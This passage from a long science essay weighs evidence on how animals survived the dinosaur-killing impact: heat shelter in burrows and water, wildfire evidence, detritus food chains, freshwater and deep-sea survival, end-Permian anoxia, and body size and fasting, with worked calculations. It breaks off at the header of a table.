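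Purdue University's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid also created a dust cloud that insulated Earth* puts the radiation dose at 17 times the level certain to kill a person. If dose is proportional to intensity, the same pulse without dust would still have delivered almost five times the lethal dose. The dust therefore matters more to whether forests burned than to whether an exposed animal died.

The study depends on the dust spreading around the whole planet while the spherules were still falling. Johnson told Physics World (*‘Lid’ of asteroid dust smothered and burned the dinosaurs, say scientists*) that he hopes to run three-dimensional simulations to see whether the vapour expands as the team expects. This is worth checking because Morgan's work shows that an uneven spread of debris leaves some regions much cooler than the average. If the dust did cover the planet, the study answers the objection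 about shielding. If it didn't, the heat was probably still lethal across much of the world, including North America, and the impact winter must have killed the exposed animals in the regions the heat missed.

### Did the forests burn?

Much of the dispute has been about fire, but Robertson and colleagues' argument depends only on the heat. A heat pulse strong enough to ignite forests everywhere would certainly have killed animals everywhere.

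Hadden, Belcher and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental assessment of the ignition of forest fuels*, tested whether such heat could ignite forests. They used four halogen lamps, programmed to rise and fade like the heat pulses in Morgan's model. They chose severe cases, for places in the direction the asteroid was heading, and assumed a cloudless sky. Dry pine needles and oak leaves burst into flame in four of the five pulses, within a minute in the most intense ones. Dry branches charred or smouldered but never flamed. Needles from live pine burned in only one pulse, a long one for places 7,000 to 8,000 kilometres from the impact.

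These results are evidence against a single worldwide firestorm, but weaker evidence than they first appear. The pulse that ignited the live needles was the only one in which the debris became finer and faster over time. The modellers consider that the most realistic assumption and expect it would strengthen the pulses at intermediate distances too. But the "live" needles contained only about 16% water, and Hadden and colleagues note that wetter plants would be much harder to ignite.

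Even the four heat pulses that did not ignite the live needles would have severely burned an exposed animal standing beside them. In those pulses, the needles lost a third to almost half of their mass as they dried out and began to break down.

The rocks leave it unclear whether wildfires were extensive. *Assessing the Evidence for Extensive Wildfires at the Cretaceous-Tertiary Boundary* finds that boundary rocks at eight sites across North America contain less charcoal than ordinary Cretaceous rocks from the same area. Hadden and colleagues report an average of 225 charcoal particles per cubic centimetre, compared with almost 49,000 uncharred plant fragments. They also cite clumps of pollen in Wyoming that seem to have come from intact flower parts, which a fire in the treetops would have destroyed.

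Robertson and three colleagues replied in 2013 that these counts do not account for how quickly the layer formed. If a centimetre of ordinary mud takes a century to settle and contains four grains of charcoal, while a centimetre of impact debris settles in a year and contains one, the debris has less charcoal, but its charcoal arrived 25 times as fast. University of Colorado Boulder's *CU study provides new evidence ancient asteroid caused global firestorm on Earth* (2013) reports that this correction turned the apparent shortage of charcoal at the boundary into an excess. The correction is sound in principle, but it shows only that more was burning than usual, not that everything burned.

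Soot is the best evidence for enormous fires, but there may be too much of it for fires alone to explain. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the soot at about 10% of the carbon in all plants above ground today. Forest fires turn only 0.1 to 2% of what they burn into soot, so even at the highest rate the fires would have had to burn five times today's vegetation. Cretaceous forests may have been denser, but the gap is large, and some researchers think much of the soot came from rocks at the impact site. According to the abstract of the 2013 reply, which Creisler circulated in *K-Pg extinction global firestorms*, the site could not have supplied nearly enough.

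Robertson and colleagues proposed a better test in 2004. If the heat burned off vegetation before most of the debris settled, there should be no leaves directly beneath the debris on ground that was dry at the time. The test does not apply to swamps and lakes, because leaves underwater would not have burned. So far, the physical evidence of wildfires comes only from North America, according to Waldek's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid may have caused firestorms* (2026).

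### How deep a burrow had to be

Soil absorbs infrared in its top millimetre or so, and heat travels deeper only by conduction. Robertson and colleagues calculate that soil 10 centimetres down would take 2 to 20 hours to warm by 1 °C, even under a surface at about 1,000 kelvin (730 °C). They conclude that any burrow deeper than 10 centimetres was safe.

This calculation seems to contain a mistake. The paper gives the thermal conductivity of soil as 0.0024 to 0.024 watts per metre per kelvin, which would make soil a better insulator than still air, at about 0.026. Typical measured values are about 0.3 for dry sandy soil and 2 for waterlogged soil. The printed numbers would be about right in watts per centimetre per kelvin, so the error is probably one of units. With conductivity 100 times higher, the standard equation for heat flowing into a deep solid gives roughly 4 to 36 minutes for the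 same 1 °C of warming.

A rise of 1 °C is harmless, however, and a surface at 1,000 kelvin is unrealistically hot for this pulse. Ground that receives 10 kW/m² stops warming at about 650 kelvin (375 °C), because it then radiates heat as fast as it receives it. A more useful estimate supposes that dry ground jumps from 20 °C to this limit, stays there for the whole pulse and then returns to 20 °C. Real ground would heat up more slowly but also stay warm afterwards, and these errors roughly cancel. For a short pulse, the greatest temperature rise at a given depth is then approximately:

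0.93 × surface rise × diffusivity × length of pulse ÷ depth²

Diffusivity measures how fast heat spreads through a material, and for dry soil it is about 0.23 square millimetres per second. An hour at 10 kW/m² raises the surface temperature by 355 °C, so the rise at a depth of 10 centimetres (100 millimetres) is 0.93 × 355 × 0.23 × 3,600 ÷ 100², or about 27 °C. The temperature at that depth peaks about an hour and a half after the heating ends. Doubling the depth cuts the rise to a quarter.

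The table gives this method's results for the pulses proposed so far, using the full equation for the three-hour case. The calculation assumes each pulse stays at its peak throughout, which exaggerates the heating. The dust row uses 3.5 times Goldin's peak and a duration of 30 minutes, the figure an outside geophysicist gave in Smithsonian magazine. That row is only illustrative because Johnson's own pulse may have had a different shape.

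| Pulse | Rise at 10 cm in dry soil | Rise at 30 cm in dry soil |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kW/m² for 1.5 minutes (near the crater) | 1 °C | Under 1 °C |
| 20 kW/m² for 7.5 minutes (far from the crater) | 5 °C | Under 1 °C |
| 6 kW/m² for 25 minutes (Goldin) | 9 °C | 1 °C |
| 21 kW/m² for 30 minutes (Goldin's peak with dust) | 19 °C | 2 °C |
| 10 kW/m² for 1 hour (Robertson and colleagues) | 27 °C | 3 °C |
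| 10 kW/m² for 3 hours (Robertson and colleagues) | 73 °C | 9 °C |

So 10 centimetres of soil is enough for the weaker pulses but not for the one in the original argument. Soil at that depth that started at 20 °C would reach 47 °C after the hour-long pulse, too hot for most mammals to survive for long. Keeping the rise below 15 °C takes about 15 centimetres of dry soil for a one-hour pulse and 25 centimetres for a three-hour one.

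Wet soil conducts heat better than dry soil, but its surface stays near 100 °C until the water boils away. If the top layer stayed wet, the temperature 10 centimetres down would rise by about 17 °C in the hour-long pulse and 34 °C in the three-hour one. In wet or dry soil, a burrow 30 centimetres deep would have protected its occupant from every pulse in the table. The argument still holds after the correction for animals that dig proper burrows, but not for those that hide under a few centimetres of earth.

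The correction can also be used to test how strong and long the pulse was. An hour at 10 kW/m² would have warmed dry soil by about 90 °C at a depth of five centimetres, enough to kill most roots and seeds. Ferns spread soon after the impact, which Hadden and colleagues take as evidence that the heat did little damage to buried stems, spores and seeds. If many of the surviving plants grew back from shallow parts, the pulse was probably weaker or shorter than Robertson and colleagues assumed. But stems buried deeper would have survived either way, and spores could have blown in from elsewhere.

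Burrows have other dangers besides conducted heat. Smouldering roots or peat could heat the ground long after the sky had cooled, and a large fire overhead could use up the oxygen. Robertson and colleagues suggest that, if lack of oxygen was a problem, burrowing animals would have done best where there was little to burn, such as in deserts, on mountains or near the poles.

Water was the safer shelter. It absorbs this radiation in its top few thousandths of a millimetre, and most of the heat goes into evaporation. An hour at 10 kW/m² would have evaporated at most about 1.5 centimetres of water. Even if a pond one metre deep had kept all the heat, it would have warmed by only about 9 °C.

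Animals that had to surface often were in more danger. Most diving birds stay down for a minute or less, then spend about as long on the surface, and their outer feathers shed water instead of holding a protective film of it. Robertson and colleagues think these feathers would soon have singed, letting water soak the down beneath. The wet down might have protected birds in choppy shallows.

Because water shelters organisms from heat, the heat cannot explain the extinctions at sea. In *The Two-Extinction Model for the K-Pg Extinctions*, Robertson, Lewis and colleagues therefore propose that heat and fire were the main causes of death on land, while the impact winter killed ocean life months to years later.

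### Out of the trees

Family trees of living mammals offer a different kind of evidence. In *Ecological selectivity and the evolution of mammalian substrate preference*, Hughes, Berv and colleagues (2021) classed 164 lineages, covering most living families, as nesting or sleeping in trees always, often or hardly ever. They then used statistical models of how lineages switch between these habits to estimate where their ancestors lived.

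Most of the lineages that crossed the boundary seem to have lived outside trees or in them only part of the time. The team found that lineages later moved into trees at least 10 times on one version of the family tree and 11 on another. Tree squirrels and dormice, for example, descend from survivors that did not depend on trees.

Birds show a similar pattern. Daniel Field and colleagues argued in 2018 that the collapse of the world's forests wiped out tree-dwelling birds, and that the ancestors of today's perching birds and other tree-dwellers moved back into the trees once the forests recovered. Hughes and colleagues, who include Field, consider the evidence for birds stronger than that for mammals because it comes from fossils as well as the family tree. Mammal skeletons from around the boundary are mostly too fragmentary to show where the animals lived.

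These results fit the shelter hypothesis, since burrowing mammals count as non-arboreal, but they fit the loss of forests equally well. Mammals that needed trees would have lost their homes and much of their food whether the forests burned within hours or died in the dark over the following months, so a heat pulse isn't needed to explain the pattern. The "non-arboreal" category also doesn't separate burrowers from other mammals that stay out of trees, such as bats that roost in caves.

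Animals that lived on open ground, with neither a burrow nor water, could help show whether heat or forest loss better explains which animals survived. Heat should have killed them, while forest loss should have affected them much less. The ancestors of pheasants and quail may have been such animals, and if so, their survival supports the forest-loss explanation. The extinction of dinosaurs in open country supports the heat explanation, though hunger could also have killed them.

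The mammal study has a more basic limitation, which is that it includes only living mammals and their reconstructed ancestors. It leaves out the tree-dwellers that died out, so it can't measure how living in trees affected the odds of survival. If few mammals lived in trees just before the impact, most survivors would have been ground-dwellers even if habitat had made no difference. Some much older fossil mammals were climbers, including one from about 160 million years ago, but most of the few later Cretaceous mammals whose habits are known were not. The models show a burst of shifts away from living in trees around the time of the extinction, but the dates are uncertain enough that the burst could have come earlier.

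Early relatives of primates are the main exception. In most versions of the analysis, their lineage was living in trees when the asteroid struck or moved into them very soon afterwards. Marsupials may be another exception, though that result weakens when the team allows for uncertainty in the family tree. The late Cretaceous mammal *Deccanolestes* also seems to have lived in trees, as did its relatives after the extinction.

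Neither explanation easily accounts for tree-dwelling survivors. Robertson and colleagues allow that a deep hole in a large tree might have sheltered animals for a short time, and the branches Hadden tested rarely burned, so a brief heat pulse need not have killed everything in the canopy. The animals would then have needed either some surviving forest or the ability to live on the ground for a while. Hughes and colleagues consider both possible and add that small bodies and a mixed diet may have helped.

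The exception may also be only apparent. The oldest known relative of primates, *Purgatorius*, was a climber, but its fossils date from about 65.9 million years ago, shortly after the impact. If the lineage is no older than that, its ancestors could have lived on the ground during the extinction and moved into the trees as the forests grew back.

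## Living without sunlight in rivers, lakes and the deep sea

Animals that escaped the heat pulse in burrows or water still had to find food during the impact winter. In the simulation by Senel's team, photosynthesis stopped for almost two years, and few active animals can fast for that long. Many survivors may have lived on detritus, the dead organic matter that had built up before the darkness.

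### Living and dead food

A food chain based on living plants passes the sun's energy to animals quickly. In the open sea, drifting algae called phytoplankton grow within days, tiny animals eat them, and fish eat the tiny animals. On land, *Triceratops* ate growing plants and *Tyrannosaurus* ate *Triceratops*. A food chain based on detritus starts with dead material. Leaves fall into a stream, fungi and bacteria soften them, insect larvae eat the softened leaves, and fish eat the larvae. This energy also comes from sunlight, but the leaves may have captured it years earlier.

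Sheehan and Hansen (1986), in *Detritus feeding as a buffer to extinction*, grouped end-Cretaceous animals by whether their food chains were based on living or dead plants. Dinosaurs, open-water animals and seabed filter feeders suffered most, and all of them depended directly on living plants or phytoplankton. Losses were lighter among seabed scavengers, deposit feeders (which swallow mud and digest the organic matter in it), small insect-eating mammals and stream animals, whose food chains were based on dead plant matter, or detritus. Sheehan and Hansen proposed that dust had stopped photosynthesis for several months and that the detritus lasted long enough to feed these animals until it resumed. Two years without photosynthesis would be harder to survive this way.

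### The Montana count

The best-known evidence comes from eastern Montana, where J. David Archibald and Laurie Bryant compiled a database of fossil vertebrates from below and above the boundary. Sheehan and Fastovsky (1992) divided these species into freshwater and land-dwelling ones in *Major extinctions of land-dwelling vertebrates at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary, eastern Montana*. After correcting for rare species, they found that 90% of the freshwater species had survived but only 12% of the land-dwelling ones.

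Their corrected sample had 63 species, of which 31 survived. Only one way of dividing those totals gives both percentages:

| | Survived | Died out | Odds of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshwater species | 27 | 3 | 27 ÷ 3 = 9 |
| Land-dwelling species | 4 | 29 | 4 ÷ 29 = 0.14 |

The odds ratio is very large, about 65, but imprecise, because only three freshwater species died out and only four land-dwelling species survived. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 320.

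The ratio depends even more on how researchers count mammals. None of the 13 mammal species in the sample survived, which is a problem for a hypothesis first used to explain the survival of small insect-eating mammals, among other animals. But Sheehan and Fastovsky counted a species as a survivor only if it reappeared in the younger rocks of the study area. Mammals evolved fast after the impact, so a lineage could survive under a new species name. Archibald counted lineages and included other parts of western North America, and found that 12 of 27 mammal species survived. In his full count of 107 vertebrate species, 76% of freshwater species and 28% of land-dwelling species survived, an odds ratio of about 8. That count also includes five sharks and rays, all of which disappeared. Sheehan and Fastovsky had left them out because the younger rocks nearest the boundary contain no habitat close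 to the sea.

In *Limitations on K-T Mass Extinction Theories Based upon the Vertebrate Record*, Archibald and Bryant show how much such choices affect the overall survival rate. A simple count gives 33%. Leaving out extremely rare species and counting mammal lineages raises it to 55%, or to 72% if dinosaurs are also left out. Of the 33 missing species other than dinosaurs, 22 have fewer than ten known specimens each, so some may have survived even though no later fossils have been found. Freshwater species did better under both ways of dividing the data, with odds of survival eight times as high under one and 65 times as high under the other.

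The difference has several possible explanations. Archibald and Bryant point out that a shallow inland sea was retreating and that swamps were replacing well-drained ground. These changes would favour turtles over lizards in Montana even without an asteroid, although a local change in drainage can't explain why dinosaurs vanished worldwide. Robertson and colleagues argue that water protected the organisms living in it from the heat pulse. Energy needs are a third possibility, since all the freshwater species in the count were cold-blooded, while most of the land species were mammals or dinosaurs.

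Lizards are also cold-blooded, so comparing the freshwater species only with them removes much of the difference in energy needs. Three of the seven common lizard species survived, which lowers the odds ratio from 65 to 12, with a 95% range of about 2 to 80. Something about living in fresh water therefore probably helped. But the lizards had no water to shelter them from the heat, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of food from that of shelter.

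A comparison with the sea is better for that purpose, because animals there had the same protection from the heat. In *K-Pg extinction patterns in marine and freshwater environments*, Robertson, Lewis and colleagues (2013) set out to explain why fresh water nevertheless lost a smaller share of its species. William Lewis, a freshwater ecologist and co-author, estimated that the sea lost about half its species and fresh water only 10% to 22%, according to HuffPost. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the marine figure is worldwide, while the freshwater evidence came entirely from a small region in Montana, as lead author Douglas Robertson told National Geographic (Than, 2013, *Freshwater Creatures Less Affected by Dino-Killing Asteroid*). Than's article also gives the marine loss as half of all "groups" rather than species, and if the groups are genera, the loss of species was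 larger. Even so, the gap is wide, and it needs an explanation other than heat.

### How long dead matter lasts

A simple calculation shows when detritus could make the difference. Suppose that before the impact, new dead matter arrived as fast as old matter decayed, and that animals ate a fixed share of what decayed. If plants then stopped growing, the stock would shrink by half in every half-life, and so would the food it provided each year:

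food supply as a share of normal = ½ ^ (years without growth ÷ half-life)

The half-lives in the table are assumptions, chosen to run from soft plankton remains to large logs and soil.

| Half-life of the dead matter | Supply after 2 years | Supply after 30 years | Time until supply falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Almost none | None | 3 months |
| 1 year | 25% | Almost none | 3 years |
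| 5 years | 76% | 2% | 17 years |
| 20 years | 93% | 35% | 66 years |

A tenth of the normal supply is an arbitrary threshold for keeping a small population alive. If a hundredth were enough, every time in the last column would double. With a threshold of a tenth, a half-life of just over seven months is enough to last through two years of darkness. Thirty years without growth would require a half-life of nine years, so only animals that could live on old wood or soil would have a chance. Nobody proposes 30 years of darkness, but temperatures took longer than that to recover in Brugger's simulations, and plants may have grown poorly for part of that time.

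Doubling the stock of dead matter makes it last only one half-life longer. If the die-off left ten times the usual amount, food with a half-life of one month would last about three months longer, and food with a half-life of one year about three years longer.

As a rule of thumb, detritus decays half as fast for every 10 °C of cooling. In water 10 °C colder, animals would get half as much food from it at first, but the supply would take twice as long to run down. Turtles also need less food in the cold, whereas mammals need more, so the same stock of detritus could support turtles for longer.

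The shortest half-lives are a problem for the marine half of Sheehan and Hansen's argument. *Trophic group and the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Levinton, 1996) argues that most deposit feeders depend on organic matter sinking from the water above. They would have starved almost as quickly as the filter feeders, possibly within three to six months, especially on the continental shelves. At the table's threshold, a half-life of one to two months would give the same timing. Nuculoids, a group of small clams that suffered relatively few losses, are often cited as deposit feeders that survived. Levinton suggests they may have done well because many lived in deeper water, because they diversified more readily at high latitudes, or because they could withstand something other than hunger.

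Rivers are better off because much of their detritus is leaves, wood and soil, which decay slowly. Robertson, Lewis and colleagues add that fresh water is in direct contact with soil, which keeps renewing the supply. Stream animals can therefore feed on detritus from the whole valley, not just what is already on the stream bed.

But detritus from the soil feeds river animals only if water carries it into the river. Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, simulated three different amounts of soot from the impact. Rain and snow on land decreased by 45–70% for two years with the least soot, and by 60–85% for five years with the most. Frozen ground would have reduced runoff further. River animals may therefore have received less detritus from the land when they needed it most, although the detritus already in the water would have decayed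 more slowly in the cold.

### Dormancy, springs and ice

By 1996 Sheehan had widened the explanation, suggesting with Coorough and Fastovsky in *Biotic selectivity during the K/T and Late Ordovician extinction events* that many survivors either ate detritus or could resist starvation. This is more plausible than detritus-feeding alone but harder to test, because almost any small or cold-blooded survivor could count as starvation-resistant.

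Robertson, Lewis and colleagues list four advantages of fresh water besides detritus: dormancy, groundwater at moderate temperatures, oxygen from flowing water, and animals already used to variable conditions. Robertson told Than that dormancy and refuges were probably more important than detritus.

Many freshwater animals can bury themselves or their eggs in mud and wait, which few marine animals need to do. A dormant egg does not eat, so the species hardly depends on the food supply until the egg hatches. Dormancy explains the survival of large animals less well. A turtle that can hibernate for five months would still need food for the other nineteen months of a two-year winter, or would have to hibernate for much longer than it was used to.

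Groundwater stays at a steady temperature because heat moves slowly through the ground. If the surface suddenly cooled by 26 °C, the drop in the global average that Brugger and colleagues simulated, and stayed that cold, water 20 metres down would cool by about 2 °C in three years and 9 °C in ten, assuming a typical diffusivity for wet ground (0.7 square millimetres per second). Springs fed from that depth could have kept patches of river and lake warm through the worst of the winter, provided that rain or meltwater still topped up the groundwater. Such refuges work far better for a cold spell of a few years than for one of several decades.

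Ice also protects the water beneath it. The standard formula for ice on still water gives about 3 metres of bare ice after a year at −22 °C, the average for tropical land in the coldest year of the same simulation. Sixteen years at that temperature would produce about 13 metres. Ponds and small streams would freeze solid, but deep lakes would still have liquid water under the ice.

The drawback of ice is that it stops oxygen from entering the water. In the dark, algae produce no oxygen, while decaying matter continues to use it up. Fast-flowing rivers would have been safer, since tumbling water takes up oxygen from the air. Scientific American's *Dinosaur-Killing Comet Didn't Wipe Out Freshwater Species* reports the researchers' argument that freshwater animals already cope with low oxygen every year, when inland waters ice over.

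This argument may not hold for Montana, where most of the evidence comes from. Crocodilians lived there, and Kaiho and colleagues note that living crocodilians occur only where the coldest month averages above 15 °C. If their Cretaceous relatives had similar needs, Montana's lakes seldom froze. The local animals may instead have been used to droughts and stagnant pools, which would have prepared them for low oxygen but not for cold.

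The survival of crocodilians is also evidence against the most severe impact winters. Three of the four common species in Montana survived, and because crocodilians have to surface to breathe, they would have drowned if ice had covered the water. Kaiho and colleagues conclude that the cold must have been milder than the near-freezing conditions in earlier models. The low sulfur estimate by Rodiouchkina and colleagues also supports milder cooling. But crocodilians could have died out in Montana and returned from somewhere warmer, and the fossils there cannot rule this out.

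David Fastovsky, who did not take part in the 2013 study, told Than it was the first coherent account he had seen of how such an extinction might work, but he doubted that anyone could test parts of it. For example, he thought the model implied that marine food chains collapsed sooner than freshwater ones, but researchers cannot currently use fossils to distinguish events a few months or years apart. Robertson disagreed that the model implied this. He thought that both collapsed at about the same pace and that lakes and rivers recovered sooner.

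### Fish in Colorado and worms in North Dakota

Wilson, Huang and colleagues, in *Freshwater fish and the Cretaceous/Palaeogene boundary* (2024), compared fish vertebrae from two sites in Colorado that are less than 400 metres apart and were once part of a winding river. One site dates from about 57,000 years before the Cretaceous/Palaeogene boundary and the other from about 128,000 years after it.

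The team sorted most of the vertebrae into 15 types by shape, without knowing at first which site each had come from. Of the 12 types present before the boundary, 10 were still there afterwards, which suggests that freshwater fish survived well. However, some vertebrae matched nothing else, and eight of these came from the older site. In the worst case, each of the eight belonged to a separate species that died out, and 10 of 20 kinds were lost. The true loss is probably between 2 of 12 and 10 of 20, but one type can include several species, which would hide further losses.

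The balance among the fish clearly changed. The most common type in the older sample made up 17% of the fish. The most common type in the younger sample made up 36%, though it had been rare before, with a single known specimen. Overall diversity was still lower 128,000 years after the impact. Wilson and colleagues also found no sign in the family trees of living fish of a general burst of new species after the boundary, which might have followed if most freshwater fish had been wiped out. Only three large groups, relatives of carp and of tetras, seem to have diversified soon afterwards. Wilson and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that these groups were lucky.

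So freshwater communities suffered even though most of their lineages survived. The Colorado sites cannot show how the fish survived the darkness, because the samples are 185,000 years apart. Fish could have disappeared from that stretch of river and returned from elsewhere many times between samples.

*Fossil Worm Burrows Reveal Very Early Terrestrial Animal Activity* (Chin, Pearson and Ekdale, 2013) describes a dense network of burrows in North Dakota, about 6 centimetres above the boundary clay. The burrows are horizontal, average 5 millimetres across and seem to contain droppings full of clay. Earthworms that eat their way through soil make similar burrows today.

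Earthworms fit the detritus hypothesis well. They live underground and eat dead matter, they can go dormant, and their egg cases can stay unhatched until conditions improve. They are also food for many birds, mammals, amphibians and fish. Damage on fossil leaves suggests that many plant-eating insects had disappeared, and Chin and colleagues argue that worms would have been especially valuable prey as a result.

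The burrows' age weakens their link to the impact winter. From typical rates at which mud and peat build up, Chin and colleagues estimate that the 6 centimetres of rock between the clay and the burrows took about 500 to 1,700 years to form. The worms were probably burrowing 1 to 20 centimetres below the surface at the time, which adds another 130 to 2,500 years. The burrows are therefore some 650 to 4,300 years younger than the impact, and the darkness had ended centuries before they were made. Most of the rock is coal, the remains of plants that grew after the impact, so these worms were eating new detritus. Their ancestors must have survived the darkness somewhere, and old detritus is a likely food for them, but the burrows are not evidence that they ate it.

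### The deep seabed

The deep sea is always dark, but its animals still depend on sunlight because they eat what sinks from the surface. The exceptions are communities around hot springs and gas seeps, which live on chemical energy. When the phytoplankton stopped growing, animals that fed on sinking food should have run short too.

Kaiho and colleagues estimate that 90% of seabed foraminifera species nevertheless survived, although nearly all the planktonic foraminifera died out. Alegret, Thomas and Lohmann (2012) reason in *End-Cretaceous marine mass extinction not caused by productivity collapse* that enough food must have kept sinking to support the seabed species.

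They were arguing against a well-known interpretation of the chemical record. Phytoplankton take up carbon-12 more readily than the heavier carbon-13. As their remains sink and decay, they move carbon-12 from the surface to deep water. Shells that form near the surface therefore normally contain relatively more carbon-13 than shells from the seabed. After the impact, this difference collapsed. Some geologists inferred that almost nothing was growing at the surface, which they called a "Strangelove Ocean". Others proposed a "Living Ocean", where plankton grew but little of it sank. In either case, the seabed would have received very little food until the difference returned.

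The difference was missing for far longer than the darkness lasted. In a sample of deep-sea mud that averages 4,000 years, two years without any sinking food would make up 0.05% of the record, so the collapse that geologists measured must reflect something that lasted thousands of years. If the seabed had been without food for all that time, most of its foraminifera should have died out. Most survived, so some food must have been reaching them. Something else, such as a change in which species were making the shells, must explain at least part of the chemical change.

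The survival of the foraminifera is much less informative about the two years of darkness. Foraminifera might have survived a complete break in the food supply, and such a break could have left no chemical trace. Each one is tiny and needs little food, and some living species can go dormant. The plankton that died in the first weeks would have sunk and fed the seabed for a while. The deep seafloor is also so large that a species could have lost nearly all its members and still had survivors somewhere.

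Levinton argued that deposit feeders in some parts of the deep sea would also have starved quickly. If he is right, the survival of life on the seabed suggests that the break in food was shorter than Senel's model implies or was never complete. Kaiho's simulations allow for an incomplete break. Sunlight at the surface fell by 50–90%, depending on the amount of soot, but in all three cases enough remained for photosynthesis on land and in the top 50 metres or so of the sea. These simulations leave out the fine dust that causes most of the darkness in Senel's model, so they probably overestimate the light. Even so, a small amount of growth near the surface would fit the seabed fossils better than none.

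Whatever happened to the food supply was brief. Cooling made surface water sink, and in Brugger's simulations this mixing brought up nutrients from the deep, so plankton would have had plenty to grow on when the light returned. Sea creatures were living in the Chicxulub crater less than a decade after the impact, according to Yeager's *Life Reemerged Just Years After Dinosaur-Killing Asteroid Impact*.

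The deep sea also offered protection from cold. In Kaiho's simulations, the surface cooled by up to 9 °C, while water 600 metres down cooled by less than 1 °C, and that took more than 15 years. Nautilids, shelled relatives of the ammonites, lived deeper than most ammonites and survived. Kaiho and colleagues attribute their survival to the milder cooling at depth. In the plankton model by Ying and colleagues, however, darkness killed more plankton near the surface than cold did.

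But surface species could not simply move down. Planktonic foraminifera spend at least part of their lives near the surface, so the calm water below did not protect them. As with the trees and foxes of the ice ages, the species that survived in the deep were mostly those that already lived there.

### Warm water with too little oxygen

Lakes, rivers and the deep sea gave much less protection at the end of the Permian. The main problems were warm water and decay that required more oxygen than the water held, rather than darkness.

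A cubic metre of fresh water in contact with air holds about 11 grams of oxygen at 10 °C but only 7.5 grams at 30 °C. Breaking down one gram of carbon takes 2.7 grams of oxygen, so less than three grams of carbon would use up all the oxygen in the warmer water. By the same rule of thumb, decay would also be about four times as fast at 30 °C as at 10 °C. Detritus that could feed animals through a cold, dark winter can therefore suffocate them in a hot, still lake.

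Mays and colleagues found in *Lethal microbial blooms delayed freshwater ecosystem recovery following the end-Permian extinction* (2021) that algae and bacteria multiplied in the lakes and rivers of Australia's Sydney Basin after the forests collapsed. The blooms began before any sign of new vegetation and kept returning for more than 100,000 years. For the next three million years, many lakes and rivers were short of oxygen and probably toxic. The researchers attribute the blooms to heat and the loss of forests and soil, which sent nutrients into the water. Food from the soil may have sustained river animals after the Chicxulub impact, but in the Sydney Basin, nutrients from the soil helped to poison them.

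Fossils from northern Xinjiang also show heavy losses. In *Ecological dynamics of terrestrial and freshwater ecosystems across three mid-Phanerozoic mass extinctions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 14 communities of land and freshwater animals that lived there across 121 million years. They grouped 436 species by diet, size and habitat, worked out which groups could have eaten which, and generated 100 possible food webs for each community. In these webs, they then cut the growth of plants and algae step by step and recorded how many animals starved.

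Each simulated food web withstood modest cuts, but extinctions jumped once the cuts reached a threshold. That threshold averaged about 63% just before the end-Permian extinction and 57% just after it, when results also varied much more between food webs. The next two communities were similarly fragile, and stability returned only in the Middle Triassic. The drop in the threshold is modest, and the model tests how deep a cut a community can withstand, not how long it can live on stored detritus. The loss of species and of whole ways of feeding, among aquatic animals as well as insects, is more direct evidence that fresh water was not a general refuge.

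These communities came from the same part of China as South Taodonggou, where Peng and colleagues found a food chain in place within 75,000 years of the extinction. Both results can be right, because Huang and colleagues combined fossils from many places, and a regional average may not reflect conditions in one well-watered valley. But Huang's results make it less likely that life fared as well far beyond South Taodonggou.

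The deep sea also lost its advantage. Warm surface water holds less oxygen and sinks less readily, so less oxygen reached the bottom, and much of the deep ocean became uninhabitable for animals. The evidence is patchy because nearly all the deep seafloor of that age has since sunk into the Earth's interior, leaving geologists to rely on slivers that ended up on land in Japan and a few other places. Seabed foraminifera lost most of their known species, but those with a good fossil record lived mainly on shallow shelves.

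Waves stir air into shallow seawater, so it might have been a refuge when deeper water was not. Beatty, Zonneveld and Henderson proposed such a "habitable zone" in *Anomalously diverse Early Triassic ichnofossil assemblages in northwest Pangea* (2008). In Canadian rocks, they found a surprising variety of burrows and trails in sediments laid down within reach of storm waves, at a time when most of the seabed elsewhere was nearly lifeless. Burrows and trails show that animals were active where the traces are found, whereas currents can carry shells in from elsewhere. Researchers can rarely tell which species made them, though, so the traces cannot show which lineages the zone saved.

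Shallow water also heats up most. The surface may have stayed cool enough off Canada's coast, which was well north of the equator, but it could have been lethally hot in the tropics. *Anoxia/high temperature double whammy during the Permian-Triassic marine crisis and its aftermath* (2014) argues that the tropical refuge was a narrow band at middle depths, below the hottest water and above the water without oxygen. Small foraminifera that tolerated low oxygen but not heat disappeared from the shallows and did well on the slopes below. Heat and lack of oxygen also make each other worse because animals need more oxygen as they warm, an effect the Metabolic Index measures. Further warming would narrow the band from above and below until no depth was both cool enough and rich enough in oxygen for animals to survive.

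## Small bodies and low energy needs

An animal that needs little food can survive where one that needs more starves. A large animal can go longer without eating than a small one, but a given food supply supports far fewer large animals.

### Fasting time and population size

A mammal's energy use rises with its mass, but less than proportionally. Biologists usually describe the relationship with a power law:

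energy use in watts = B × (mass in grams)^0.75

A mammal's energy use in watts is roughly B × M^0.75, where M is its mass in grams. *The dynamics of starvation and recovery* (Yeakel, Kempes and Redner, 2016) gives B as 0.018 for a resting mammal and 0.047 for one active in the wild. An active 100-gram mammal therefore uses about 1.5 watts, a 60-kilogram one 180 watts and a 5-tonne one 5,000 watts. The largest weighs 50,000 times as much as the smallest but uses only about 3,300 times as much energy.

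Large mammals also tend to carry proportionally more fat. By the formula that Yeakel and his co-authors use, fat makes up about 5% of a 100-gram mammal and 16% of a 60-kilogram one, while muscle makes up about 38% of both. If an animal dies once it has burned all its fat and muscle, it can last for:

time in seconds = (7,000 ÷ B) × (mass in grams)^0.25 × ln(full mass ÷ mass without fat and muscle)

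Here 7,000 is the energy in joules that a gram of body tissue releases, and ln is the natural logarithm. A 60-kilogram mammal without its fat and muscle would weigh 46% of its full mass, so the last term is ln(1 ÷ 0.46), or 0.78. At rest, the animal would last about 55 days. This is realistic, since the ten Irish hunger strikers who died in 1981 survived for 46 to 73 days.

The number of animals an area can support follows a similar rule. The ecologist John Damuth compared plant-eating mammals from around the world and found that population density is proportional to body mass to the power of −0.75. *Size-Energy Relationships in Ecological Communities* explains that a population's energy use is its density multiplied by the energy use of each animal. The two powers cancel, so a population of large animals uses about as much energy as a population of small ones but contains far fewer individuals.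 The table uses a slightly steeper version of the rule from Yeakel and colleagues. The table's last column assumes that numbers fall in proportion to food.

| Mammal | Time to starve if active | Time to starve at rest | Number in 1,000 km² | Number on 1% of the usual food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
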